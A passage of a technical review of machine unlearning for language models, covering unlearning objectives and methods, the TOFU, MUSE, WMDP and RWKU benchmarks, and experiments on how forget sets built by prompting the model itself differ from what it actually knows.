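# Self-Generated Forget Data for Machine Unlearning in Language Models

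## Machine unlearning and the forget set

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never learned a chosen target. For a language model, the target can be a person, a book, a field such as virology, or a way of behaving. Most methods train the model further, adjusting its weights until it gets worse at producing text that contains the target. This text is called the forget set, and it usually comes from existing documents. In a newer group of methods, an engineer prompts the model to state what it knows about the target, then trains it to forget those answers, which are called self-generated forget data.

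### What unlearning is for

Much of the motive for unlearning comes from privacy law. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which let people ask for information about them to be deleted. Language models sometimes recite personal details from their training text. Copyright is another motive, and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points to lawsuits such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI*.

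Another reason for unlearning is safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge remains in the model, where anyone who gets past the refusal can reach it. A model without the knowledge could not supply it even if the refusal failed.

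A publisher who wants a novel removed from a model objects to the model reproducing the text, whereas a person who wants her address removed objects to the model revealing it at all. Jha, Allouah and colleagues argue in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) that a model that no longer reproduces a song's lyrics should still be able to identify who wrote it.

The perfect solution in principle is to delete the offending documents and retrain from scratch. If $D$ is the whole training corpus, $D_f$ the part to forget and $D_r$ everything else, called the retain set, then a model trained only on $D_r$ is correct by definition. Exact unlearning means producing a model statistically identical to that one. Retraining a large language model is rarely affordable even once, and deletion requests keep arriving. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. If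 the law allows 30 days for each request, the company cannot wait for the second request and retrain once for both.

So nearly all the research concerns approximate unlearning, in which an update that needs little compute should bring the model's behaviour close to that of the retrained model. Researchers still use the retrained model for comparison, mostly in small experiments. For real models, as Xu, Du and colleagues note in *From Domains to Instances* (2026), the full training corpus is typically unavailable, so an outsider could not retrain the model even if they could afford to.

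### The objective and the main methods

Xu and colleagues write the standard objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{unlearn}}(x;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Minimising the forget term makes the model worse on the forget set. The retain term pulls the other way and protects utility, meaning how well the model still does on everything outside the target. In practice the retain set is a small sample or a stand-in such as Wikipedia text. The methods below differ mainly in the forget term, and all of them take $D_f$ as given.

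**Gradient ascent (GA)** is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, an early survey by Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), lists work that applied it to models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. However, the loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show with a simple classifier that an example's effect on the weights stays constant even after the model has forgotten it. The weights drift further at every step, and a language model trained this way soon produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

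**Gradient difference** restrains gradient ascent by minimising the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) draws one random retain example for every forget example, so that the compute needed stays in proportion to the size of the request. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods for making three small code-writing models forget outdated library functions. Gradient difference, though crude, gave the best overall balance. Plain gradient ascent forgot strongly but disrupted more of what the models should have kept.

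**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** changes the forget term itself. It adapts a form of training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the forget-set answers as dispreferred. For each of those answers, let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to it, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The loss is

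$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, whereas gradient ascent's objective runs off to minus infinity. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight,

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}},$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. Lee and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$. At that setting the weight reaches one half when the answer's probability has dropped to about 1/59,000 of its original value. That sounds drastic, but for a twenty-token answer it means only that each token is a little over half as likely as before. Zhang and colleagues prove, for logistic regression, that the weights drift logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO and linearly under gradient ascent. The gentleness has a price: in the comparison by Liu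 and colleagues, NPO preserved more than the aggressive methods and forgot less.

**Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU)**, introduced by Li and colleagues, trains on the model's activations, the internal vectors passed from layer to layer, instead of its output. The engineer picks a layer and draws one random direction. Training then pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a long vector in that direction, while keeping those on retain text as they were in the original model. Later layers have difficulty processing the displaced activations. Training changes the weights of only three layers. Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

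**Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** limits what training can change, and it can be combined with any of the losses above. The original weight matrices stay frozen. For each chosen matrix, the engineer trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the original, so training adjusts far fewer numbers. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses these adapters for unlearning. Si and colleagues also describe methods that unlearn by subtracting a trained adapter from the model's weights.

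### How researchers measure forgetting

Four public benchmarks recur in this literature.

For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all the pairs and then tries to remove what it learned about 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, whose pairs form the forget set. Since the model could only have learned about these authors from the fine-tuning data, it takes little compute to produce a second model that was never trained on the forget set, which serves as the retrained baseline.

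The two models are compared by their truth ratios. For each question in the forget set, the truth ratio is the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the unlearned model's ratios and the yardstick's ratios could come from the same distribution. A value above 0.05 means only that the test found no significant difference between them. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts, so one score near zero makes the overall figure low.

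None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05, even when forgetting only 1 per cent of the authors, and one unlearned model's answer to a question about an author's career ended in "running running running". Zhang and colleagues later found that NPO with a retain term was the only method in their comparison to pass 0.05 on the 10 per cent task while keeping most of the model's utility.

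MUSE tests unlearning on real text, the Harry Potter novels and BBC news articles, using six criteria. Three concern what the model reveals: whether it can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data. The other three concern the company running the model: whether the model remains useful, whether the method can handle large forget sets, and whether it can handle successive requests. The privacy measure treats both abnormally low and abnormally high loss on a text as failures, because either can reveal that the text was in the training data. MUSE compared eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most reduced verbatim and factual recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

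WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A successful unlearning method lowers accuracy towards the 25 per cent expected from random guessing without lowering scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. RMU reduced the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent on the biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent on the cybersecurity ones, while its overall MMLU score fell by one point. However, scores fell greatly on the virology and computer security parts of MMLU, which test ordinary knowledge closely related to the knowledge being removed.

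*RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) covers 200 famous people whom models learned about in pre-training. Its 13,131 forget probes are fill-in-the-blank sentences, plain questions, and adversarial prompts that use tricks such as role play or asking the question in reverse. Another 11,379 probes form a neighbour set, which tests closely related facts that the model should retain. Models that had stopped giving the facts in answer to plain questions were more likely to give them in response to the fill-in-the-blank and adversarial probes.

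Success at drawing out a model's knowledge of RWKU targets may not carry over to the people most likely to request deletion, because the targets are famous. Maini and colleagues expect real requests to come from people who appear in only a few documents, and they wonder what it would even mean for a model to forget a former president. A model can write pages about Stephen King, one of the RWKU targets, but probably much less, and less accurately, about a private citizen.

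### Why a forget set is hard to get

Maini and colleagues divide the real-world unlearning problem into two parts, finding a forget set and then running an effective unlearning routine, and say that TOFU addresses only the second. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, so the field's default test does not cover finding a forget set.

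Jin and colleagues point out that the training corpus, the obvious source for a forget set, is closed even for most models with public weights. An open corpus is of limited help, because a model may have learned a single fact from many places. Jha and colleagues searched an open training mix for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found exact five-word matches covering 94.2 per cent of the song. The matching spans came from at least 147 documents. Other copies of the lyrics appear in a Python file on GitHub and in a restaurant review about a sandwich.

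They then tested whether search could assemble the forget set. They used BM25, a standard keyword-search method, to build forget sets for requests of 50 songs and books each, and applied an NPO variant to six models. When the search ran over pre-training data, the number of passages a model could reproduce fell on average by 21.4 per cent for the requested works and 23.4 per cent for works that nobody had asked to remove, so the unlearning was not selective. Using the exact passages from the scoring as the forget set nearly eliminated the requested text but also suppressed much of the other text, which means better retrieval alone would not have solved the problem.

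Even when the right text is available, the requester may not want to hand it over. For example, a patient who wants her medical history removed from a model would have to give that history to whoever runs the unlearning. Jin and colleagues call this secondary information leakage. A thorough forget set for hazardous knowledge would also serve as a manual. Li and colleagues wrote their questions about material that borders on the dangerous knowledge, because a direct collection of it would help attackers.

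The person requesting deletion also cannot see what the model has memorized. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a person who discovers that a model reveals some of her personal information. She can list what she wants deleted, but her list may leave out details the model memorized and include others it never learned, and the paper finds that both errors do harm. The main argument for asking the model is that it is the only available source of direct evidence about what it memorized.

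### Four degrees of self-reliance

Methods differ in how much somebody outside the target model, the model due for unlearning, has to know or possess beforehand.

Using existing documents is the most demanding option. Li and colleagues gathered biology papers from PubMed and documents from GitHub, and MUSE uses the novels and articles themselves. Another language model can write the text instead. Xu and colleagues describe a method by Zhu and colleagues in which GPT-4o-mini writes textbook-style chapters about a domain. Xu and colleagues object that GPT-4o-mini's knowledge differs from the target model's, so the chapters may not match what the target model has to forget. Both kinds of text are external forget data.

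The target model can also answer prompts that someone else supplies and that already contain part of the content. Liu and colleagues did this with code. They collected real programs in which an outdated function might come up, sampled five continuations of each from the model, and kept only the cases where the function appeared. The same 145 pairs of old and new functions yielded 3,043 forget examples for Qwen2.5-Coder and 2,117 for StarCoder2, so what belongs in a forget set evidently depends on the model.

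The target model gets only a name in the setting with the least outside help. Jin and colleagues set the task this way in RWKU and have the original model write the forget corpus. Kim and colleagues call such a setting data-blind, meaning that nobody has access to the training data or a list of facts to remove. It is hard to separate this setting clearly from one with supplied prompts, because someone still has to write the instructions around the name. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 write the prompt templates for a method in which the target model generates all the forget text.

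Earlier work on classifiers had already made surrogate data from the network itself. EMMN, one method that *Jellyfish* (2026) describes, optimises noise to raise the network's loss on the class to forget, and makes a second batch that lowers the loss on the other classes to repair the damage. Unlike a classifier, which has a fixed list of classes, a language model has no list of the information it holds about a person, so the contents of the forget set depend on what the prompts draw out.

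## What goes wrong when the forget set differs from what the model knows

A forget set from prompts or a person's own list rarely contains exactly what the model knows. Kim and colleagues call this mismatch forget-set misalignment, and it can cause two problems. Under-unlearning happens when the forget set omits something the model knows, so the model can still reveal it. Out-of-knowledge unlearning happens when the forget set includes something the model never learned, so training changes the weights even though there is nothing to remove.

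Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of mismatch in a controlled experiment. It isn't obvious that either should matter much. A model that forgets half of what it knows about an author might lose the other half too, and making a model less likely to give an answer it would never have given sounds harmless.

### A test with invented authors

TOFU describes 200 fictitious authors, so an experimenter can decide exactly what the model learns about them. The experiment targeted 20 of them and used 15 of the 20 question-answer pairs about each, divided into three groups of five.

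| Group | Did the model learn it? | Did the request include it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested facts | yes | yes |
| Omitted facts | yes | no |
| Never-learned facts | no | yes |

Kim and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the requested and omitted facts and on all 20 pairs for each of the other 180 authors. The pairs about those 180 authors are the retained facts, which unlearning should not affect.

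They then ran plain gradient ascent, with no retain term, on two different forget sets. The incomplete request consisted of the 100 requested facts. The over-broad request consisted of the same 100 plus the 100 never-learned ones. (It still left out the omitted facts, so strictly speaking it had both faults.)

### How an update on one fact reaches another

Write $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$ for the model's average loss on a set of facts $D$, and $g_D$ for the gradient of that loss, a list with one number per weight giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. One step of gradient ascent on the forget set $F$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights to

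$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F .$$

For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the first-order Taylor approximation is

$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_D(\theta) + \langle g_D, \delta\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Putting $\delta = \eta\, g_F$ gives the change in loss on $D$ that comes from one forgetting step on $F$:

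$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle .$$

Forgetting $F$ also damages $D$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, but not if they are at right angles. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had already used this inner product, which it calls the G-effect, to compare unlearning losses. Here it is used to compare forget sets.

Gradient ascent tends to damage everything a little, so a rise in loss on the omitted facts doesn't by itself mean that forgetting has spread to them. Kim and colleagues therefore subtract the rise on the retained facts. With $L^+$ for the requested facts, $L^-$ for the omitted ones, $N^+$ for the never-learned ones and $R$ for the retained ones, they define a targeted forgetting effect

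$$E_{\text{tf}} = \Delta\mathcal{L}(L^+) - \Delta\mathcal{L}(R) \approx \eta\big(\lVert g_{L^+}\rVert^2 - \langle g_{L^+}, g_R\rangle\big)$$

and an entity generalization effect, which measures the spread to omitted facts about the same author:

$$E_{\text{eg}} = \Delta\mathcal{L}(L^-) - \Delta\mathcal{L}(R) \approx \eta\big(\langle g_{L^+}, g_{L^-}\rangle - \langle g_{L^+}, g_R\rangle\big).$$

Both take the incomplete request as the forget set.

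For example, suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.01, and the gradients are $g_{L^+}=(3,1)$, $g_{L^-}=(0,1)$ and $g_R=(0,1)$. The first weight affects only the requested facts, while the second affects every fact about an author. One step on the requested facts raises their own loss by $0.01\times(9+1)=0.10$ and raises the loss on both the omitted and the retained facts by 0.01. Targeted forgetting is therefore $0.10-0.01=0.09$, and the spread is $0.01-0.01=0$. If the omitted facts also depended on the first weight, with a gradient of $(2,1)$, their loss would rise by 0.07 and the spread would be $0.07-0.01=0.06$.

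Now add an equal number of never-learned facts, with gradient $(0,4)$. The loss is an average over the forget set, so its gradient becomes $\tfrac12(3,1)+\tfrac12(0,4)=(1.5,\,2.5)$. One step now raises the loss on the requested facts by 0.07 and on the retained facts by 0.025. The gap between them has halved, to 0.045, and the collateral damage is two and a half times what it was. In general, for two groups of equal size,

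$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(R) \approx \tfrac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{L^+}, g_R\rangle + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{N^+}, g_R\rangle .$$

Because of the averaging, adding never-learned facts doesn't necessarily increase the damage. Adding them would reduce it if their gradient overlapped with $g_R$ less than the gradient of the requested facts does. Whether they do harm therefore depends on the size of the second inner product, which has to be measured.

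The estimate holds for one small step. It ignores curvature and assumes a plain gradient step, whereas most people train language models with optimisers that rescale the update for each weight. A single measurement can't be extrapolated to later steps either. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues tracked gradient ascent on TOFU over about 60 steps, the size of the G-effect on the forget set grew from about zero to 350,000. Kim and colleagues recompute the inner products at every step and use them only to predict which sets the model will get worse on and in what order. They measure the model directly to find out how much worse it gets.

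### Results after 60 steps

The figures are the average probability the model gives to the correct answer.

| Facts | Before unlearning | Incomplete request | Over-broad request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retained (other invented authors) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

When the request was incomplete, targeted forgetting barely spread to the omitted facts. They lost a good deal of probability, but so did facts about authors not mentioned in the request. Relative to the retained facts, the requested facts fell by an extra 0.346 and the omitted ones by an extra 0.035, about a tenth as much. The gradients showed the same pattern, with $E_{\text{tf}}$ rising sharply while $E_{\text{eg}}$ stayed near zero. This suggests that a person who lists half of what a model knows about her would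 get targeted forgetting for that half and very little for the rest.

The over-broad request hardly improved forgetting of the requested facts and did far more damage elsewhere. The inner product between the never-learned and retained gradients stayed much larger than the one between the requested and retained gradients. The extra damage was not simply a result of more forgetting. After 48 steps, the over-broad run had forgotten slightly less of the requested facts (0.350, against 0.327 for the incomplete request), yet the retained facts were already down to 0.435, against 0.669.

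The damage looks milder in the model's written answers. Kim and colleagues also report ROUGE-L, which here measures the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. On retained facts, it ended at 0.640 after the incomplete request and 0.609 after the over-broad one. The gap was wider earlier, after 24 steps, when the scores were 0.807 and 0.701. Kim and colleagues call the loss of utility severe, which fits the probabilities better than the written answers.

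### What else could explain the damage

The over-broad forget set differs from the incomplete one in size as well as content, with 200 pairs instead of 100. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that larger forget sets reduced utility more, and thought the extra training steps were the likely reason. That can't explain a difference here, because both runs lasted 60 steps. At the batch size of 16 that Kim and colleagues give for TOFU, each run processed 960 pairs, which is almost ten passes through the smaller set and almost five through the larger.

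Still, the comparison lacks a control run on 200 pairs that the model had learned. The requested and omitted facts together would have made such a set, and it would have matched the model's knowledge of the targets perfectly. Another result in the same paper suggests that the missing control matters. Kim and colleagues applied gradient ascent to all 400 pairs that the standard TOFU model had learned about 20 target authors, so the forget set had no omissions and no excess. The probability of retained answers fell from 0.989 to 0.331, lower than with the over-broad request. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the starting models differed, but plain gradient ascent evidently damages retained knowledge even when the forget set matches what the model knows. With gradient difference, which adds a retain term, the probability of the same answers was 0.843.

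It is also unclear why unlearning a never-learned fact does harm. Kim and colleagues argue that its gradient has no memorised target and so overlaps broadly with everything else. A simpler possible explanation is that the model gives the answer a low probability. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to its score has size $1-p$. That is 0.005 for a token at 0.995 and 0.95 for a token at 0.05. At the start of the over-broad run, the never-learned answers therefore had much larger gradients than the well-learned ones, so that half of the forget set could dominate the update.

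Work on the loss function gives this some support. Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the excess damage from gradient ascent to the weight it gives tokens that are already improbable. They corrected for this by multiplying each token's term in the loss by a power of the token's probability. In a test that removed 10 per cent of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B, with a retain term in place, plain gradient ascent cut their score for retained knowledge from 0.83 to zero. The weighted version left it at 0.66 and still removed nearly all of the target knowledge. With this weighting, improbable answers that the model never learned should hardly change it. NPO lacks this protection at first, because every answer starts at full weight, however improbable it was.

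If forget data does harm because it is improbable under the model, self-generated data should be less harmful than the never-learned facts in this experiment, because a model assigns fairly high probability even to claims it has made up. Ma and colleagues had a model write questions about an invented author and answer them with its most probable words. They then replaced growing shares of these pairs with the true ones, keeping the forget set at 20 pairs. Forgetting improved for most methods, and utility stayed about the same. If the self-generated pairs had been as harmful as the never-learned facts, utility should have risen as the true pairs replaced them.

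Kim and colleagues report less reassuring results from larger forget sets. They compared three sets covering 20 TOFU authors, each produced by a different prompting method, including their own, CONFS. Claims from outside the training data made up 91, 68 and 54 per cent of these sets, and unlearning raised the loss on retained facts by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively. This order fits the excess account, but the sets also differ in size and style. The most damaging set consists of bare answers such as a date or a city, while TOFU's own answers are mostly full sentences, so the wording may have been as improbable under the model as the content.

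The model learned about the invented authors last, through fine-tuning, and such knowledge is fragile. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with fictitious ones in two models that handle images and text. Under NPO with identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pre-trained knowledge decayed much more slowly. The requested and retained facts in the three-way experiment both came from fine-tuning, so the forgetting and the collateral damage may both be larger than they would be for a real person. Chew and colleagues also object to testing a model on the same examples it was trained to forget. The 0.312 for requested facts comes from such a test, and the model might reveal more if the questions were reworded.

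These objections barely weaken the omission result, because it compares omitted with retained facts within a single run, where the size of the forget set and the number of steps are the same for both. The excess result compares two runs, so the missing control makes it much weaker.

### Cases where forgetting does spread

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against the omission result. Pal, Wang and colleagues discarded a random 95 per cent of the forget set and unlearned with the rest, on both WMDP and MUSE. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 30.5 per cent with the full set and to 28.0 per cent with a random 5 per cent of it. The two unlearned models' general exam scores were within a point of each other. The small sets needed more training, though.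 With 1 per cent of the data, it took over 70 passes to match the result of one pass over the full set.

The kind of target probably explains much of why leaving out 95 per cent did no harm there, while leaving out half did so much in TOFU. Papers on dangerous biology share a vocabulary, and Pal and colleagues got most of the effect by training only on keywords from the small subset. They suspect that the forget examples are correlated, and that the effect might shrink considerably if the examples were independent. In TOFU, an invented author's birthplace and favourite genre have little in common except the author's name.

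The two papers also measure success differently. Kim and colleagues' score subtracts the damage to similar facts that the model should keep. Pal and colleagues check utility on a broad exam, where losing harmless biology knowledge would barely change the score. When asked to continue a passage about the bacteria that turn up in urine cultures, their unlearned models produced strings of symbols and broken words. Such a model has forgotten the omitted 95 per cent, but it has probably forgotten a lot of ordinary medicine too. In some of their tests, models that had unlearned from small subsets also recovered the knowledge faster and more fully after fine-tuning on unrelated material such as school mathematics problems.

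Unlearning a fact may disrupt other facts that share its form more than those that share its subject. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that making a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris also disrupts facts that resemble this one only superficially, because most of the internal activations behind it are common to many such sentences. This would explain why scores on the omitted and retained facts in TOFU fell almost together, since all of them are questions and answers about writers' lives. The same paper found that the update did not disrupt false statements. It measured disruption by cosine similarity, which is symmetric, so unlearning a false statement should not disrupt true ones either. That conflicts with the strong overlap Kim and colleagues found between never-learned and retained facts, perhaps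 because a one-word answer behaves differently from a whole sentence.

Two smaller results also differ on the effect of coverage, the share of the model's knowledge of the target that appears in the forget set. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), lower coverage weakened unlearning and left scores on the neighbour set fairly stable, which is consistent with the TOFU experiment. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), the model forgot the target completely at both coverage levels tried, but raising coverage to nearly 90 per cent preserved more of its other knowledge. So an incomplete forget set doesn't always leave target facts in the model, but a method aggressive enough to remove them anyway may also damage other knowledge.

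A forget set can cover all the target facts and still leave out others that imply them. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly. They used NPO with a retain term to unlearn 100 such facts from the Harry Potter books in Gemma4-31B, and scored the result on a scale where 1 means that every chain of supporting facts has been broken.

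| Forget set | Chains broken (0 to 1) | Answers to nearby questions left unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 100 facts only | 0.387 | 93% |
| Plus all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 20% |
| Plus the cheapest selection that cuts every chain found | 0.583 | 84% |

The model did know the extra facts here, unlike the never-learned facts in TOFU. This excess comes from trying to fix an omission.

Repeatedly prompting a model for what it knows is likely to bring out facts that a single question missed, but also guesses. A forget set can therefore leave out things the model knows or include things it never learned. A method for building one needs to measure both how much of the model's knowledge of the target the set contains and how much of the set the model had learned.

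## Asking the model directly with fixed prompts

The simplest way to use self-generated forget data is to ask the model what it knows about a target, then train it to forget its answers. The engineer writes the prompt once, changes only the name for each target, and does not adapt later questions to the model's answers.

### Asking for a biography

Jin and colleagues had the original model write RWKU's forget corpus, using a prompt that starts with a one-sentence introduction, for example that Stephen King is an American author known as the "King of Horror". The prompt continues "You know Stephen King very well" and asks for a short biography. The introduction was a summary of Wikipedia text, so the prompt gives the model a little outside information.

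*From Anchors to Supervision* instead describes RWKU's forget data as coming from Wikipedia passages and GPT-4. That description fits the test questions, which GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia pages. Jin and colleagues dropped the questions that LLaMA3-8B could not answer, and people checked the rest. The mix-up probably arose because the benchmark's test questions are called the "forget set" and its training text the "forget corpus".

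Two of the biographies of King, for example, both give his birth date, birthplace, mother's name and wife's name, so the second adds less new information than its length suggests. One dates *Carrie* to 1973 instead of 1974, and the other gives King four children instead of three. One also opens with "That game is afoot!" Gradient ascent acts on every token, so it trains the model away from that phrase as well as the facts.

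For comparison, Jin and colleagues also trained on Wikipedia's descriptions of the same people. That corpus was smaller, so they ran four passes through it instead of the three they ran through the biographies. The table gives ROUGE-L recall, from 0 to 100, for gradient ascent on all the weights, averaged over 100 people. A good method lowers the first column and leaves the second unchanged.

| Model and forget data | Questions about the target | Questions about neighbours |
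| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-8B, before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B, its own biographies | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Wikipedia | 41.4 | 68.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, before unlearning | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, its own biographies | 21.6 | 50.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, Wikipedia | 42.2 | 54.6 |

The test questions came from Wikipedia, which should have favoured the Wikipedia corpus. Yet the biographies removed as much knowledge from LLaMA3, with less damage to neighbouring knowledge, and about three times as much from Phi-3. Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia text contains a lot of irrelevant knowledge, while the model's own text is closer to what it remembers. They may well be right, but the two corpora differed in size, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each method. On Phi-3 the biographies also did more damage to neighbouring knowledge, so part of the difference could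 be due to stronger training.

The biographies did worse on a test of whether an attacker can tell that the model was trained on passages about the target. LLaMA3's loss on such passages rose only from 226.7 to 258.6, so an attacker probably still could. Training on Wikipedia raised the loss to 1,640.9, but it also more than tripled the loss on unrelated passages. All these results are for removing one person at a time. When Jin and colleagues tried to remove 30 people at once with gradient ascent, the model began to collapse.

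They used similar prompts to make data for other unlearning methods. To train the model to refuse, they had it write questions about each person and paired them with answers such as "I'm not sure." One of these questions asks about a novel King never wrote, loosely based on *Richard III*, so the model was learning to refuse a question about something it had made up.

### Asking for questions and answers

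Ma and colleagues added a check for made-up answers. They prompt the model to write a set number of questions about an author's "main information", giving it a few worked examples, and keep only new questions that contain the author's name. The model then answers each question by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. To check the answers, the model judges five times whether each resulting statement is correct, with the yes and no options in shuffled order. They keep a question-answer pair only if the model chooses yes every time. *From Anchors to Supervision* later named this method DirectQA and used it as a baseline.

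This check tests only whether the model's answers are consistent, so a false answer that the model keeps giving will pass. That does little harm here, since the aim is to remove whatever the model would output. The check may do more harm when it discards a correct answer that the model gives inconsistently, because another prompt might still elicit it.

To see how much the forget set matters, Ma and colleagues made models unlearn 20 invented TOFU authors one at a time. For each author, they compared unlearning with 20 question-answer pairs the model wrote itself and unlearning with the 20 true pairs it had learned from. The figures below show the average probability of the true answers after unlearning. Before unlearning, it was 0.991 for Llama-2-7B and 0.927 for Phi-1.5.

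| Method | Llama-2, true pairs | Llama-2, self-written | Phi-1.5, true pairs | Phi-1.5, self-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.344 |
| Gradient difference | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.184 | 0.514 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.034 | 0.508 | 0.075 | 0.757 |

Switching to self-written pairs weakened NPO most. Gradient ascent on Llama-2 still seems to have worked well, but largely because it damaged the model as a whole. The probability of correct answers about other invented authors fell to 0.477, compared with 0.783 when the forget set held the true pairs. With NPO, that probability stayed at about 0.86. Ma and colleagues conclude that current algorithms remove what is in the forget set but generalise poorly to other facts the model has learned about the same author.

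They also report forget quality, the p-value introduced with TOFU. For NPO on Llama-2, it was 0.53 with the true pairs and 0.09 with the self-written ones. I would not read much into those values alone, because a test on 20 questions per author has little power to detect a difference.

 Phi-1.5 averaged 0.066 before any unlearning, which is already above the usual threshold of 0.05. The probabilities in the table are a safer guide.

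Ma and colleagues measure coverage by matching each generated pair $f_i$ to the most similar of the $n$ true pairs $t_1,\dots,t_n$. If $m(i)$ is the number of the true pair that $f_i$ matches, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\max_{i:\,m(i)=j} B(f_i,t_j),$$

where $B$ is BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's internal vectors for their words. A true pair with no match counts as zero. Ten generated pairs can match at most ten of the 20 true ones, so their coverage cannot exceed 0.5.

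| Pairs in the forget set | Coverage | Average rounds of prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.209 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.307 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 0.366 | 17.4 |
| 40 | 0.415 | 35.8 |

Generating four times as many pairs only doubled the coverage and took 36 times as many rounds, presumably because the same prompt kept producing questions already in the set. The coverage figures may also be too high, because a wrong answer can still count if its text is similar to the correct one, as when only the birthplace differs.

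In the replacement experiment, forgetting improved as true pairs replaced self-written ones and coverage rose from 0.31 to 1. This is the main evidence that the quality of the forget set limits the removal of a whole person, but it probably overstates the effect of coverage. The true pairs are the same 20 questions and answers used in the test, so each replacement also added the test's exact wording to the forget set.

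### Supplying the questions

An engineer who already has a list of questions can have the model answer them. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* to improve fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Some knowledge from pre-training can interfere with the new task, and their method, Learning With Forgetting, tries to remove it during fine-tuning.

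The base model answers questions from a second task, and its answers become the candidates for forgetting. Nobody needs to know the correct answers. The method then scores how strongly each answer conflicts with the new task. Let $m_i$ be the change that fine-tuning on the new task makes to weight $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the model's loss on answer $x$. The score, which Jiang and colleagues call forgetting confidence, is equivalent to

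$$FC(x) = \tfrac12\sum_i F_i\,(m_i + \alpha g_i)^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how much the new task depends on weight $i$. This is the weighted distance between the fine-tuned weights and the weights after one step of learning $x$. Multiplying out the square gives

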